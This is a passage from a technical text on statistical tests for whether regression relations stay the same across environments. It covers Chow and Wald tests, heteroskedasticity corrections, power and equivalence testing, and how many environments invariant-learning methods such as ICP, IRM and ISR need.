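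Suppose a hospital has 100 monthly records, and the largest Chow statistic for a constant and a slope is F = 4.5, at month 52. If that date had been fixed in advance, the p-value would be about 0.01. On the Wald scale the statistic is 9.0, which is below both the 5% critical value (11.72) and the 10% critical value (10.00) for a search over the middle 70% of the months. Records that narrow down the date are useful because, if they place the recalibration within the middle ten months, the 5% critical value falls to 8.25 and the same data show a significant break.

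Some older tables of critical values are inaccurate. Andrews reports that the 1993 values for eight coefficients were too small, so a test at a nominal 5% level rejected true null hypotheses 8.4% of the time.

Some econometrics software instead plots a predictive Chow test for each successive observation, with a line at the 1% threshold. Whitby shows such a plot for the British money stock from 1963 to 1989. It contains nearly a hundred statistics, and one of them, around 1973, clearly crosses the line. If the tests were independent and the coefficients never changed, the chance of at least one crossing would be about 63%. Whitby still takes the crossing seriously, partly because it is large and partly because it coincides with the oil crisis.

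Finding a date also doesn't make the two periods known environments. If the analyst splits the series at the date with the largest statistic and then tests for invariance on the same data, the ordinary critical values are wrong for the same reason as before. The analyst can avoid this problem by testing on a fresh series or by taking the date from an independent record.

### The tests side by side

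| Test | Hypothesis | Main assumptions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow F test | Equal coefficients | Linear relation; normal noise with the same variance in every environment | Changes in the variance or shape of the noise |
| Predictive Chow test (ICP's Method I) | Equal coefficients and equal residual variance | Linear relation; normal noise | Moderate changes in slope; changes in the shape of the noise |
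| Wald test | Equal coefficients | Linear relation; a large sample in every environment | Changes in the variance or shape of the noise |
| Residual test (ICP's Method II) | Residuals of the pooled fit have equal mean and variance | A sample large enough to ignore errors in the pooled coefficients; roughly normal residuals | Differences in slope that cancel in the pooled fit, even opposite slopes |
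| Correlation of residuals with inputs, by environment | No correlation in any environment | A pooled model of the right shape | Changes in the constant or in the noise |
| Sup-F test | No change in coefficients at any date searched | Observations in time order; a large sample | Changes near either end of the series; brief changes that reverse |

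## How the tests behave in small samples

A test for equal coefficients can raise a false alarm, mostly because of wrong assumptions about the noise, which an analyst can often correct for. It can also miss a real difference. This mostly happens when there is too little data, and correcting the test can't make up for the missing data.

### Unequal noise in the simplest case

The simplest Chow test has no inputs at all. Each environment then has a single coefficient, its mean, and F is the square of the familiar t statistic with a pooled variance. Suppose that the first environment has 10 observations with variance 9, the second has 100 observations with variance 1, and the true means are equal. The difference between the two sample means has variance

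9/10 + 1/100 = 0.91.

The pooled test arrives at a different number. It averages the two variances over 108 degrees of freedom, which gives (9 × 9 + 99 × 1)/108 = 1.67 on average, and takes the variance of the difference to be

1.67 × (1/10 + 1/100) = 0.18.

The true standard error is therefore about 2.2 times the assumed one. A 5% test rejects when the difference exceeds 1.98 assumed standard errors, which is only 0.89 true standard errors. A normal variable falls further than that from its mean 37% of the time. Variation in the pooled variance from sample to sample raises the false alarm rate to 38%.

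If the larger environment has the variance of 9 instead, the true variance of the difference is 0.19, but the pooled test uses 0.92. The test then rejects only when the observed difference exceeds 4.4 true standard errors, which happens less than once in 10,000 samples when the hypothesis is true. The test also has little power. If the means differ by 1, it detects the difference in about 2% of samples, whereas a test with the correct standard error would detect it in about 60%.

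A formula shows what has gone wrong. In large samples, the true and assumed variances are approximately

true: σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂

assumed: σ₁²/n₂ + σ₂²/n₁

so the pooled test in effect divides each noise variance by the other environment's sample size. When the sizes are equal, the two expressions agree and the test works almost as advertised. When they are unequal, more data doesn't help, because the ratio depends only on the relative sizes. With 1,000 and 10,000 observations, the rate of false alarms is still 37%. Small differences in noise matter too: with 10 and 100 observations, a variance 1.5 times as large in the smaller environment raises the size from 5% to about 9%.

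These rejections are false alarms if the hypothesis is only that the coefficients are equal. ICP's hypothesis also requires equal noise, so for its users a rejection in the first case is correct, though only by luck.

### What econometricians found for the Chow test

One very large sample is not enough to make the Chow test reliable when the variances differ. If the second environment above had unlimited observations, the true standard error would be three times the assumed one, and the test would reject a true hypothesis 51% of the time. This contradicts Toyoda's 1974 conclusion that the test behaves well if at least one of the two samples is very large. Toyoda also concluded that even moderate differences in variance matter when both samples are small.

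Toyoda had approximated the distribution of the statistic. Schmidt and Sickles (1977), in *Some Further Evidence on the Use of the Chow Test under Heteroskedasticity*, used the exact distribution and found that unequal variances can also make the true size smaller than the nominal level. Tansel (1987), in *Testing for Structural Change under Heteroscedasticity*, summarizes the evidence from both papers. The true size is somewhat too large when the sample sizes are equal and the variances are very different, but it can be much too large or much too small when the sample sizes are unequal.

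The exact size depends on the values of the inputs, so it differs from dataset to dataset. Giles and Lieberman (1991), in *Bounds on the Effect of Heteroscedasticity on the Chow Test*, calculated limits that hold whatever the inputs are. These are some of their results for a 5% test of two coefficients:

| Observations in groups 1 and 2 | Noise variance in group 2 relative to group 1 | Lowest possible size | Highest possible size |
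|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 10 | 0% | 21% |
| 20 and 30 | 10 | 0% | 16% |
| 20 and 30 | 0.1 | 0% | 29% |
| 40 and 10 | 0.1 | 0% | 9% |
| 40 and 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 51% |

The limits are wide because they cover every possible set of inputs. When the inputs have the same spread in both groups, the calculation for two means also applies to the Chow test. With 40 observations in one group, 10 in the other, and ten times the variance in the smaller group, it gives a size of about 39%.

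Giles and Lieberman also tabulate critical values, and their own example shows how easy it is to match the noise levels to the wrong sample sizes. They test whether the relation between unemployment and job vacancies in Great Britain changed in late 1966, using 30 quarters before the change and 15 after. The statistic is F = 76.1, against an ordinary threshold of 3.23. The residual variance is 3.4 times as large in the later, shorter period, but they invert the ratio, using 0.297. They therefore use an upper critical value of 4.96, when the correct column of their table gives 10.39. The error doesn't change the test's result, because 76.1 exceeds both values.

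Time series show the same pattern. In *The Performance of Structural Change Tests*, Bação (2006) simulated a series in which each value may depend on the previous one, and changed only the noise. With 50 observations before the change, an elevenfold rise in the noise variance caused false alarms in 51% of samples when 5 observations followed the change, and in practically none when 500 did.

### Few observations per coefficient

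The Wald test estimates a separate noise variance for each environment, which avoids the pooling problem. But it compares the statistic W with a chi-squared distribution, which is correct only if those variances are known exactly. An environment with 10 observations and two coefficients has only 8 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise variance, and an underestimate makes W too large.

One can work out the effect when nearly all the uncertainty comes from that environment. W/2 then follows an F distribution with 2 and 8 degrees of freedom, and the probability that W exceeds the 5% threshold of 5.99 is

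(1 + 5.99/8)⁻⁴ = 10.7%.

In simulations, the Wald test rejects a true hypothesis too often when one group is small. In *Bootstrap Test for a Structural Break under Possible Heteroscedasticity*, Namba (2017) drew 100,000 samples with 10 observations in one group and 50 in the other. A nominal 5% Wald test rejected a true hypothesis 10.6% of the time when the smaller group was much noisier, 9.3% when the noise was equal, and 7.5% when the larger group was much noisier. In *Double Bootstrap Test for a Structural Break when the Disturbance Variance Changes*, Namba (2014) found rates between 5.2% and 6.3% with 50 observations in each group, which most users could accept.

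The size distortion grows with the number of coefficients. The most favourable case is when the noise variance is equal across environments and the analyst uses a shared estimate of it. Even then, with ten coefficients and 30 observations per environment, comparing W with the chi-squared threshold gives a size of 8.6%. With 15 observations, the size is 18%. The Chow F test would have the right size in this case, because the F distribution accounts for the variance being estimated.

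Chow tests have no exact small-sample distribution in models of several time series that predict one another. These models also have many coefficients to estimate. With five series and four past values of each, every equation has 21 coefficients and the whole system has 105. Candelon and Lütkepohl (2001), in *On the Reliability of Chow Type Tests for Parameter Constancy*, found that Chow tests on such systems reject constant parameters far too often unless the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. Bootstrap versions of the tests had false rejection rates much closer to the intended level.

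Persistence, the tendency of a series to stay near its last value, also causes false alarms when the environments are periods of time and the inputs include past outcomes. Bação simulated series in which nothing changed, with 30 observations before and 30 after the supposed change. The test rejected 5.1% of the time when successive values were unrelated, and 13.8% of the time when each value carried over 90% of the previous one's deviation from the mean. With 500 observations on each side, the rejection rate for the persistent series fell to 5.7%.

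### Correcting the false alarms

For two means, the standard remedy is Welch's test. It estimates the variance of the difference as s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂, where s₁² and s₂² are the separate sample variances, and compares the result with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom come from the data:

degrees of freedom = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² ÷ [ (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) ]

If one group has 10 observations with variance 9 and another has 100 with variance 1, Welch's test has about 9.2 degrees of freedom, barely more than the 9 that the small group provides alone. If the sample means differ by 1, the pooled t-test, which assumes equal variances, gives a p-value of 0.02, while Welch's test gives 0.32.

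In small samples, a preliminary test for equal variances also has little power, so it is a mistake to use Welch's test only when that test finds a difference, as many analysts do. Dawson, Redden and Beasley (2015), in *Performance of OLS and HCCM Estimators in Heteroscedastic ANCOVA Models*, cite earlier simulations that favour using separate variances whenever the sample sizes differ.

The same idea works for the Chow test. The numerator of F stays as it is, but the denominator becomes a weighted average of the two residual variances, in which the noise of the smaller environment gets the larger weight. When the inputs have the same spread in both environments, the average is

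(n₂s₁² + n₁s₂²)/(n₁ + n₂),

with s₁² and s₂² now the residual variances. Welch's formula then supplies the degrees of freedom for the denominator. In Gould's simulated data, where the smaller group was much the noisier, the weighted average is 36.0 if the inputs are equally spread, against a pooled variance of 29.6, so F falls from 5.01 to 4.1 and the p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.009.

Another approach is to average over the unknown noise variances. If the noise is normal, the residual sum of squares in each environment divided by the true noise variance follows a chi-squared distribution with n − k degrees of freedom. This leads to a generalised p-value:

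1. Fit each environment separately, and record the difference in coefficients and the two residual sums of squares.
2. Draw a random number from the chi-squared distribution for each environment and divide the residual sum of squares by it, which gives a plausible value for the noise variance.
3. Compute W with these two variances, and find the probability that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom exceeds it.
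4. Repeat many times and average the probabilities.

*Testing for Structural Change in Regression* (Dong, 2004) gives the equivalent formula as a single integral. *Chow-Type Tests under Heteroscedasticity* (Koschat and Weerahandi, 1992) extends the method to coefficients shared by several regressions, and uses it to study how a firm's stock return changes when the firm joins the Standard and Poor's 500. In the running example of a hundred patients, the generalised p-value for the slopes on X2 is 0.022, compared with 0.019 from the chi-squared distribution.

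With more data, the variances drawn in step 2 settle near the true ones and this test approaches the ordinary Wald test, so Dong is wrong to state that it fails to reject any hypothesis in large samples. As Dong also mentions, the test's rate of false rejections depends on the true variances, so nobody can fix it at exactly 5% in advance.

The bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. Namba's version has five steps:

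1. Fit each environment separately and compute W.
2. Multiply the residuals in each environment by √(n/(n − k)), because a least-squares fit makes residuals smaller than the noise.
3. In each environment, draw n of these residuals at random with replacement, and regress them on the environment's inputs.
4. Compute W from the two new regressions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these values of W that exceed the original.

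The residuals in step 3 are drawn without regard to the inputs, so the true coefficients are zero in both environments and the null hypothesis holds by construction. The thousand values therefore show how large W gets by chance alone. With 10 and 50 observations, Namba found that the bootstrap brought the size of a 5% test to between 4.2% and 5.4%. A double bootstrap, which resamples each resample, added little in Namba's earlier paper, although it needed 150,000 further resamples for each test.

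The ordinary bootstrap assumes that the noise within an environment is the same at all input values. If sicker patients have noisier outcomes, shuffling the residuals destroys that link. The wild bootstrap preserves it by keeping each residual with its own patient and multiplying it by a random number, such as +1 or −1. The wild bootstrap was less accurate than the ordinary one in Namba's simulations, but the noise in those simulations was constant within each group, which is when the ordinary bootstrap should do best. For time series with both persistence and changing noise, O'Reilly and Whelan, in *Testing Parameter Stability*, report good results from a wild bootstrap.

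Robust standard errors also allow the noise to depend on the inputs, but they need larger samples than many users think. Dawson and colleagues tried two common kinds, HC2 and HC3, on groups of 12 and 24. Tests using either kind rejected a true hypothesis about the slope too often in most of the simulated conditions. A more conservative test by Cai and Hayes kept its size below 5% but had less power. When the standard deviation of the noise was four times as large in the smaller group as in the larger one, the Cai and Hayes test detected a real difference between the groups in 38% of samples, compared with 52% for HC3.

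### An environment with a handful of observations

None of these corrections helps with a hospital that has contributed only three patients, because that is too few to estimate its noise variance separately. Chow's predictive test still works there, but it uses the noise variance estimated from the other environments. Godfrey (2008), in *Testing for Heteroskedasticity and Predictive Failure in Linear Regression Models*, argues that users of the test must assume equal variances because the standard robust methods do not cover it. The test also requires normally distributed noise, however many observations the other environments have.

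Andrews (2002), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, removes the second requirement. The test is for a time series with a long stable stretch and a few new observations, possibly only one. Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2016), in *Tests for an End-of-Sample Bubble in Financial Time Series*, set out the general procedure, for T earlier observations and m new ones:

1. Compute a test statistic from the m new observations.
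2. Compute the same statistic from every run of m consecutive earlier observations. There are T − m + 1 of these.
3. Reject if the new value exceeds the 95th percentile of the earlier ones.

With 100 earlier months and 3 new ones, there are 98 earlier three-month runs, and the test rejects invariance only if the new months look more unusual than about 93 of them. The noise can have any distribution, and successive months may be correlated, because the earlier runs share both features. Astill and colleagues adapted the method to detect bubbles in share prices. With 100 observations, their tests rejected slightly too often, and more often for longer runs. The problem shrank with 200 observations because more runs were available to set the threshold.

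The procedure assumes that the noise level stays the same. If the new months are noisier than the old ones, the test will tend to reject even when the coefficients have not changed, and three observations are too few to reliably tell a noisier hospital from one with different coefficients.

### The power to detect a real difference

In the running example, the slopes on X2 in A and B differ by 0.167. The variance of an estimated slope is the residual variance divided by n times the variance of the input. X2 has variance 3 in A and 6 in B, so with n patients in each environment the variances are

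A: 0.667/(3n) = 0.222/n

B: 0.833/(6n) = 0.139/n

and the standard error of the difference is √(0.361/n). The power of a two-sided 5% test is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 minus the true difference in standard errors:

| Patients per environment | Standard error | True difference in standard errors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.110 | 1.52 | 33% |
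| 50 | 0.085 | 1.96 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.060 | 2.77 | 79% |
| 200 | 0.042 | 3.92 | 97% |

With 30 patients, for example, the variable has to exceed 1.96 − 1.52 = 0.44, which happens 33% of the time. The calculation treats the noise variances as known, so the true power with 30 patients is slightly lower.

The formula can also be solved for the sample size that gives a desired power. For 80% power, it is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.361/0.167² = 102 patients per environment. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many.

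The size of the smaller environment limits the test's power. Even with an unlimited number of patients in B, having only 10 in A leaves a standard error of √(0.222/10) = 0.149 and power of about 20%. Correcting for multiple testing also reduces power. If an analyst makes ten comparisons and tests each at the 0.5% level, the power to detect this difference with 100 patients per environment drops from 79% to 49%.

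### What a non-rejection is worth

Suppose an analyst assigns a 50% probability to the slopes on X2 being equal and 50% to their differing by 0.167. With 30 patients per environment, the test fails to reject in 95% of samples if the slopes are equal and in 67% if they differ. If the test does not reject, the probability that the slopes are equal rises only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.67), or 59%. The same result would raise it to 82% with 100 patients per environment and to 97% with 200.

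The value of a non-rejection depends on the test's power to detect a particular difference, which papers that report "no significant difference between environments" often leave out. With 200 patients, a non-rejection nearly rules out a difference of 0.167, but the test has only about a 16% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04.

An analyst who wants a model to pass also has an incentive to collect less data, measure it badly or divide it into many small environments, because a non-rejection from thin data looks the same as one from good data.

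### Equivalence tests

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the coefficients differ by at least some margin, so the analyst needs evidence against a difference that large to conclude that they are similar. To test at the 5% level, the analyst computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the coefficients equivalent if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one against a difference that is too negative and one against a difference that is too positive.

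The analyst should choose the margin before seeing the data, based on how the model will be used. In the regression of lung damage on exposure, X1, the true slope is 1 in both environments. An error of d in a slope adds d² times the variance of the input to the mean squared error. In B, where exposure has variance 4, an error of 0.1 adds 0.04, or 4% of the noise variance. An analyst who can tolerate that increase sets the margin at 0.1.

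The standard error of the difference in slopes is √(1/n + 1/(4n)) = √(1.25/n). Here are three possible outcomes:

| Patients per environment | Estimated slopes in A and B | 90% interval for the difference | Test of equality | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 and 1.02 | −0.19 to 0.33 | does not reject | not established |
| 1,500 | 0.99 and 1.01 | −0.03 to 0.07 | does not reject | equivalent |
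| 50,000 | 1.00 and 1.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | rejects | equivalent |

The usual test gives the same result for the first two rows, although the first is compatible with a slope a third larger in B. In the last row, the usual test rejects a model that would work well, because with 50,000 patients even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The interval is more informative than either verdict, and a reader who prefers another margin can compare the interval with that margin directly.

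Establishing equivalence requires a large sample. With fewer than about 340 patients per environment, the interval is too wide to fit within the margins, whatever the estimates are. The study needs about 1,070 patients per environment to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the slopes are equal. Doubling the margin to 0.2 would reduce that to about 270, but slopes of 0.667 and 0.833 in the X2 regression would then count as equivalent, even though using A's slope in B raises the squared error by 20%.

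With several environments, every pair has to pass, so ten hospitals require 45 comparisons. Each comparison can use the full 5% level, because the procedure falsely declares equivalence only if a pair that truly differs passes its own test. But all 45 are less likely to pass than any one of them, so larger samples are needed. Users of ICP also need a margin for the noise variance. With 50 patients per environment and two coefficients, the 90% interval for the ratio of the two noise variances runs from the estimate divided by 1.6 to the estimate times 1.6, which is too wide to show that the variances are even within 50% of each other.

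## What can be learned from few environments

The number of hospitals limits what the tests can establish, however many patients each hospital contributes.

### Why more patients cannot replace more hospitals

The regression of lung damage (Y) on exposure (X1) and the instrument reading (X2) fails once the instrument ages. Comparing environments A and B cannot reject this regression, even with unlimited patients, because neither environment contains information about a change in the instrument. Adding a hundred environments in which only the exposure varied would not provide that information either.

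Sample size also has a limited effect when every hospital differs a little from the others. Suppose the slope of Y on X1 has a standard deviation of 0.2 between hospitals, and exposure has variance 1. If an analyst averages the estimated slopes from K hospitals with n patients each, the average has variance

0.04/K + 1/(nK).

The first term comes from the differences between hospitals and the second from the sampling of patients. Only the second contains n.

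| Hospitals | Patients in each | Patients in total | Standard error of the average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.142 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.055 |

Collecting data from a hundred times as many patients in the same two hospitals barely improves the estimate, while collecting it from twenty small hospitals gives a much better estimate with a tenth of the patients.

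### Two meanings of invariance

A claim that a relation is invariant may be about the environments in the data or about the population of environments they come from. The Chow and Wald tests address only the environments in the data. Someone who wants to use a model in a new hospital needs the claim about the population, which requires some link between the hospitals in the data and the rest.

Random sampling is one such link. Suppose the analyst has fixed a model beforehand, and a share p of all hospitals violate it, meaning that their slopes differ from the model's. The chance that k randomly drawn hospitals include no violator is (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the share of violators when none has turned up:

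upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Hospitals without a violation | Upper bound on the share that violate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Beyond about ten hospitals, the bound is close to 3/k.

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the test detects every violation. If its power is only 50%, the bound doubles, to 90% for five hospitals and 52% for ten. The figures also hold only if the model was estimated elsewhere. If we estimate the slopes from the first hospital and compare the others with it, only k − 1 hospitals count. For two hospitals the bound is then 95%, so their agreement provides almost no information about the population.

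The environments also have to be sampled at random, but hospitals that join studies tend to be large and well equipped, and nobody can draw a random sample of future years.

The other possible link is a structural assumption, such as modularity, because it also applies to unobserved environments. ICP relies on this assumption. Peters and colleagues prove that, with a valid 5% test, the variables ICP returns are all true causes with probability at least 95%, regardless of the number of environments. Having too few environments only makes the list shorter. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes the test and ICP returns no causes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that are identifiable with unlimited data.

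### One new hospital against several old ones

The number of environments also limits tests of whether a new hospital comes from the same population as the old ones. A rank test computes the same statistic for every hospital, such as the model's average error there, and checks whether the new hospital has the largest value. If all the hospitals come from the same population and are of similar size, the new one has the largest value with probability 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of old hospitals. With five old hospitals, the p-value can't be below 1/6, or about 17%, no matter how unusual the new hospital is or how many patients it has. A test at the 5% level needs at least 19 old hospitals.

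An analyst can test with fewer hospitals by assuming that slopes are normally distributed across them. The test measures how many standard deviations the new slope lies from the average of the old ones, with the standard deviation estimated from the old slopes. At the 5% level, the new slope is unusual if it is more than 2.1 standard deviations away with 20 old hospitals, 2.4 with ten, 3.0 with five and 15.6 with two. But five hospitals are too few to check whether the distribution is normal, and with two the test is useless in practice.

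### How many environments a linear model needs

Several theorems give the number of environments that are enough to rule out every non-invariant predictor under structural assumptions. Most assume unlimited data in each environment, so only the number and kind of environments matter.

The running example shows the basic idea. IRMv1's penalty is zero when the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, which gives one equation per environment. For the predictor aX1 + bX2, with s = a + b, the equation in an environment where exposure has variance v is

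s(1 − s)v + b(1 − 2b) = 0.

For this to hold at both v = 1 and v = 4, s must be 0 or 1, and b must be 0 or 0.5. That leaves four predictors: zero, X1, (X1 + X2)/2 and (X2 − X1)/2. A third value of v eliminates none, because all four satisfy the equation for every v. Adding an environment where the instrument's error changes eliminates the two that use X2.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. The analyst observes d inputs, which are linear mixtures of features with a stable relation to Y and other features that may be correlated with the noise in Y. IRM learns a representation that keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. If a single predictor on this representation is optimal in all the training environments, it is also optimal in every other environment, provided there are more than

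d − r + d/r

training environments in what they call linear general position. This condition excludes redundant environments, such as the third value of v.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that the condition fails only for exceptional sets of environments, which have probability zero if the environments' parameters come from a continuous distribution. But environments that differ in only one mechanism, like A and B, are exceptional in this sense, and real environments may well be like that. For example, a new regulation can alter exposure to a pollutant in every city without affecting any instrument.

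But the theorem can require many more environments than a particular problem needs. The simulations in the same paper had ten causes and ten effects, so a representation of the causes has d = 20 and r = 10, and the theorem requires 13 environments, but IRM recovered the causal weights well with three. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and report that two environments are often enough, though Kamath and colleagues later found a simple two-environment problem on which IRMv1 fails.

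### More environments than unstable features

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found an exact threshold on the number of environments needed in a simple classification problem. The label is +1 or −1. Given the label, the stable features follow the same normal distribution in every environment, while the unstable features have means and variances that depend on the environment. The analyst sees only a linear mixture of all the features. If there are more environments than unstable features, and the environments are not redundant, every solution that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero predictor uses only stable features. If there are no more environments than unstable features, the lowest-risk solution relies on unstable features.

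For example, suppose there are two environments and two unstable features, each with variance 1 given the label. For label +1, their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. For label −1, the signs are reversed. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but for label +1 their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments, so the best rule for predicting the label from the sum is the same in both. If the two labels are equally common, this rule is right 98% of the time, while a stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1 is right 84% of the time. In a new environment where the means for label +1 are −1 and −2, the rule based on the sum is right less than 2% of the time.

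In general, the ratio of the combined feature's mean to its variance must be the same in every environment. This gives one linear equation per environment, with the weights on the unstable features as the unknowns. A solution exists if there are no more equations than unknowns and the vectors of means are linearly independent. The example fails with a third environment in which both means are 1, because the sum of the two features has mean 2 there and no other combination of them works in all three environments.

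Minimizing training error makes the problem worse, because the combined feature carries extra information about the label. Including it lowers the error while still satisfying the constraint. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using only unstable features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower error than the best stable predictor, as in the example. In their simulations, such predictors had the lower error until the number of environments approached the number of unstable features minus the number of stable ones.

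They tested the threshold with three stable and six unstable features. The stable features gave 71.9% accuracy, and the unstable ones gave 99.8% in environments that resembled the training data. When the means of the unstable features were reversed, IRM trained on up to six environments mostly did no better than pooled training, but with seven or more it came close to the best stable predictor. Training often collapsed to the pooled solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

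### Nonlinear models

A flexible model can satisfy the invariance constraint without being invariant, and no realistic number of environments rules this out. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features in a region near the training environments and behaves like the pooled model, which uses all features, everywhere else. When there are many unstable features, almost all training cases fall in that region, so the predictor looks invariant.

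With 100 unstable features of variance 1, the constructed predictor can match the best stable predictor on all but about four in a million training cases. A sample of 100,000 training cases has a 69% chance of containing no exceptions. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, the constructed predictor behaves like the pooled model on nearly every case. Its error rate can exceed 97% if the relation between the unstable features and the label reverses strongly enough in that environment.

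Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on pooled training in nonlinear problems. Their theorem supports a weaker claim, that the IRM objective cannot exclude a predictor that does well on the training environments but fails in a distant one. It does not show that training would find such a predictor, and a network would have to learn an odd boundary around each environment to become one. The theorem more firmly supports the conclusion that a flexible model can pass any test on the training environments, with any realistic sample, and still fail in a distant environment.

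### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM uses little of the information in each environment. Some methods need fewer environments because they assume more about the stable features, which gives them more equations.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, keep the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues and offer two methods. ISR-Mean computes the average input for one label in each environment and looks for directions in which these averages do not vary. It needs one more environment than there are unstable features, the same as IRM, but avoids IRM's difficult optimisation. ISR-Cov needs only two environments:

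1. Compute the covariance matrix of the inputs for one label in each environment.
2. Subtract one matrix from the other. The part due to the stable features is the same in both and cancels.
3. Keep the directions in which the difference is zero, and train an ordinary classifier on them.

This works only if the variance of every unstable feature differs between the two environments. In the model, all unstable features share one variance, so changing that variance is enough. In real data, the method would treat an unstable feature as stable if its variance stayed the same. The user also has to know how many stable features there are. With finite data, the method is fragile when the variances are close, because sampling noise hides the difference between zero and non-zero directions.

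In simulations with five stable and five unstable features, ISR-Mean matched the best stable predictor once there were six environments, and ISR-Cov matched it with two. For part of this comparison, Wang and colleagues had to modify an existing benchmark because its environments all had the same variances. They also applied ISR-Cov to features from a neural network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with water and land backgrounds as the two environments. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 63% to 82%. The test photographs had the same two kinds of background, so this is evidence of invariance across those two environments.

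With more than two classes, each class supplies its own averages, so fewer environments can be enough. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that the number of environments can fall to the number of unstable features divided by the number of classes, rounded up, plus one. For 100 unstable features and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. This requires that the averages for different classes not repeat the same information.

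*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows the covariances of the unstable features to take almost any form, as long as they contain some random variation. Its algorithm divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round. It keeps only the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, agree across that group. A combination of unstable features may agree across one group by coincidence, but is unlikely to agree across the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining unstable features, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of unstable features. If every round removed half, about ten small groups would be enough for 1,000 unstable features, whereas IRM would need more than 1,000 environments. The paper proves that IRM and pooled training can still fail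 under these more favourable assumptions if there are no more environments than unstable features.

All these classification results that need fewer environments assume that the stable features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. ICP and IRM instead assume invariance of the outcome given the features, and the two assumptions can favor different features. In A and B, the reading X2 has the same distribution given lung damage Y because the instrument has not changed, but average exposure among patients with a given Y is 0.5Y in A and 0.8Y in B. A method that matches feature distributions given the outcome would therefore keep the reading, which is an effect of the damage, and discard exposure, which is its cause. The assumption is more natural when the label produces the features, as when a bird's species determines its shape in a photograph.

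### Environments drawn at random

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) return to random sampling and drop the distinction between stable and unstable features. They assume that some predictor in the class under consideration has reasonably low error in every environment. They aim to find a predictor whose error exceeds a chosen threshold in only a small share of unseen environments.

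Their method minimises the largest error across the training environments. Minimising the average error can fail. In a simple example of theirs, one predictor has an error of 30% in every environment. Another makes no errors in half of the environments but errs 50% of the time in the rest, which is no better than a coin toss. Minimising the average would select the second predictor, because its average error is only 25%.

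The number of environments required depends on the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest collection of environments for which, whatever subset one picks, some predictor in the class does well on that subset and badly on all the others. If the dimension is D, the share of unseen environments with a high error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of the order of

(D log²k + log(1/δ))/k

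after training on k environments. A lower bound has almost the same form. With δ = 5% and natural logarithms, log(1/δ) is 3.0, which recovers the bound of about 3/k for a model fixed beforehand. The term with D is the price of choosing the model on the same environments. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it does not give an actual number of hospitals.

Each environment must also have enough data to estimate its error rates. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) claims that the number of observations needed per environment falls in proportion to 1/E as the number of environments E grows, down to a fixed minimum. The proof mistakenly assumes that one predictor trained on all environments fits them at least as well, on average, as separate predictors trained on each, when the reverse is true. If two environments have the same inputs, but the label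 is always 1 in one and always 0 in the other, any single predictor is wrong half the time on average however much data there is, whereas the stated bound would go to zero.

Zheng's bound on the error in new environments also contains a term for how far their distributions are from the training distributions. That term doesn't shrink with more observations per environment, and it can exceed the largest possible loss, which would make the bound uninformative.

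| Result | Environments needed | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues | More than d − r + d/r | A predictor that is invariant in training is invariant everywhere | Linear model; no redundant environments |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | More than the number of unstable features | IRM uses stable features only | Two classes; normal features; linear mixture |
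| ISR-Mean | Number of unstable features plus one | Recovers the stable features | As above; number of stable features known |
| ISR-Cov | Two | Recovers the stable features | As for ISR-Mean; variance of the unstable features differs |
| Iterative feature matching | Grows with the logarithm of the number of unstable features | Recovers the stable features with high probability | As for ISR-Mean; randomly varying covariances |
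| Dwork and colleagues | Roughly proportional to the domain shattering dimension | Low error in most unseen environments | Random environments; one predictor good in all of them |

### Merging environments

Analysts often decide what counts as an environment. If they have many small hospitals, they may merge some to gain statistical power. Peters and colleagues show that merging doesn't make ICP reject the true causes more often than intended, because a relation that is the same in every hospital is also the same in any mixture of them. But merging can hide differences between the hospitals, so fewer causes may be identifiable.

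Suppose four hospitals have 25 patients each, and two are like A and two are like B. A Wald test on the slopes for X2 detects the difference about 35% of the time when it treats the four separately. Merging the two like A and the two like B raises the power to 50%, because the test then has only one difference to estimate. If each merged group instead contains one hospital of each kind, the groups follow the same distribution and the power falls to 5%, the false alarm rate.

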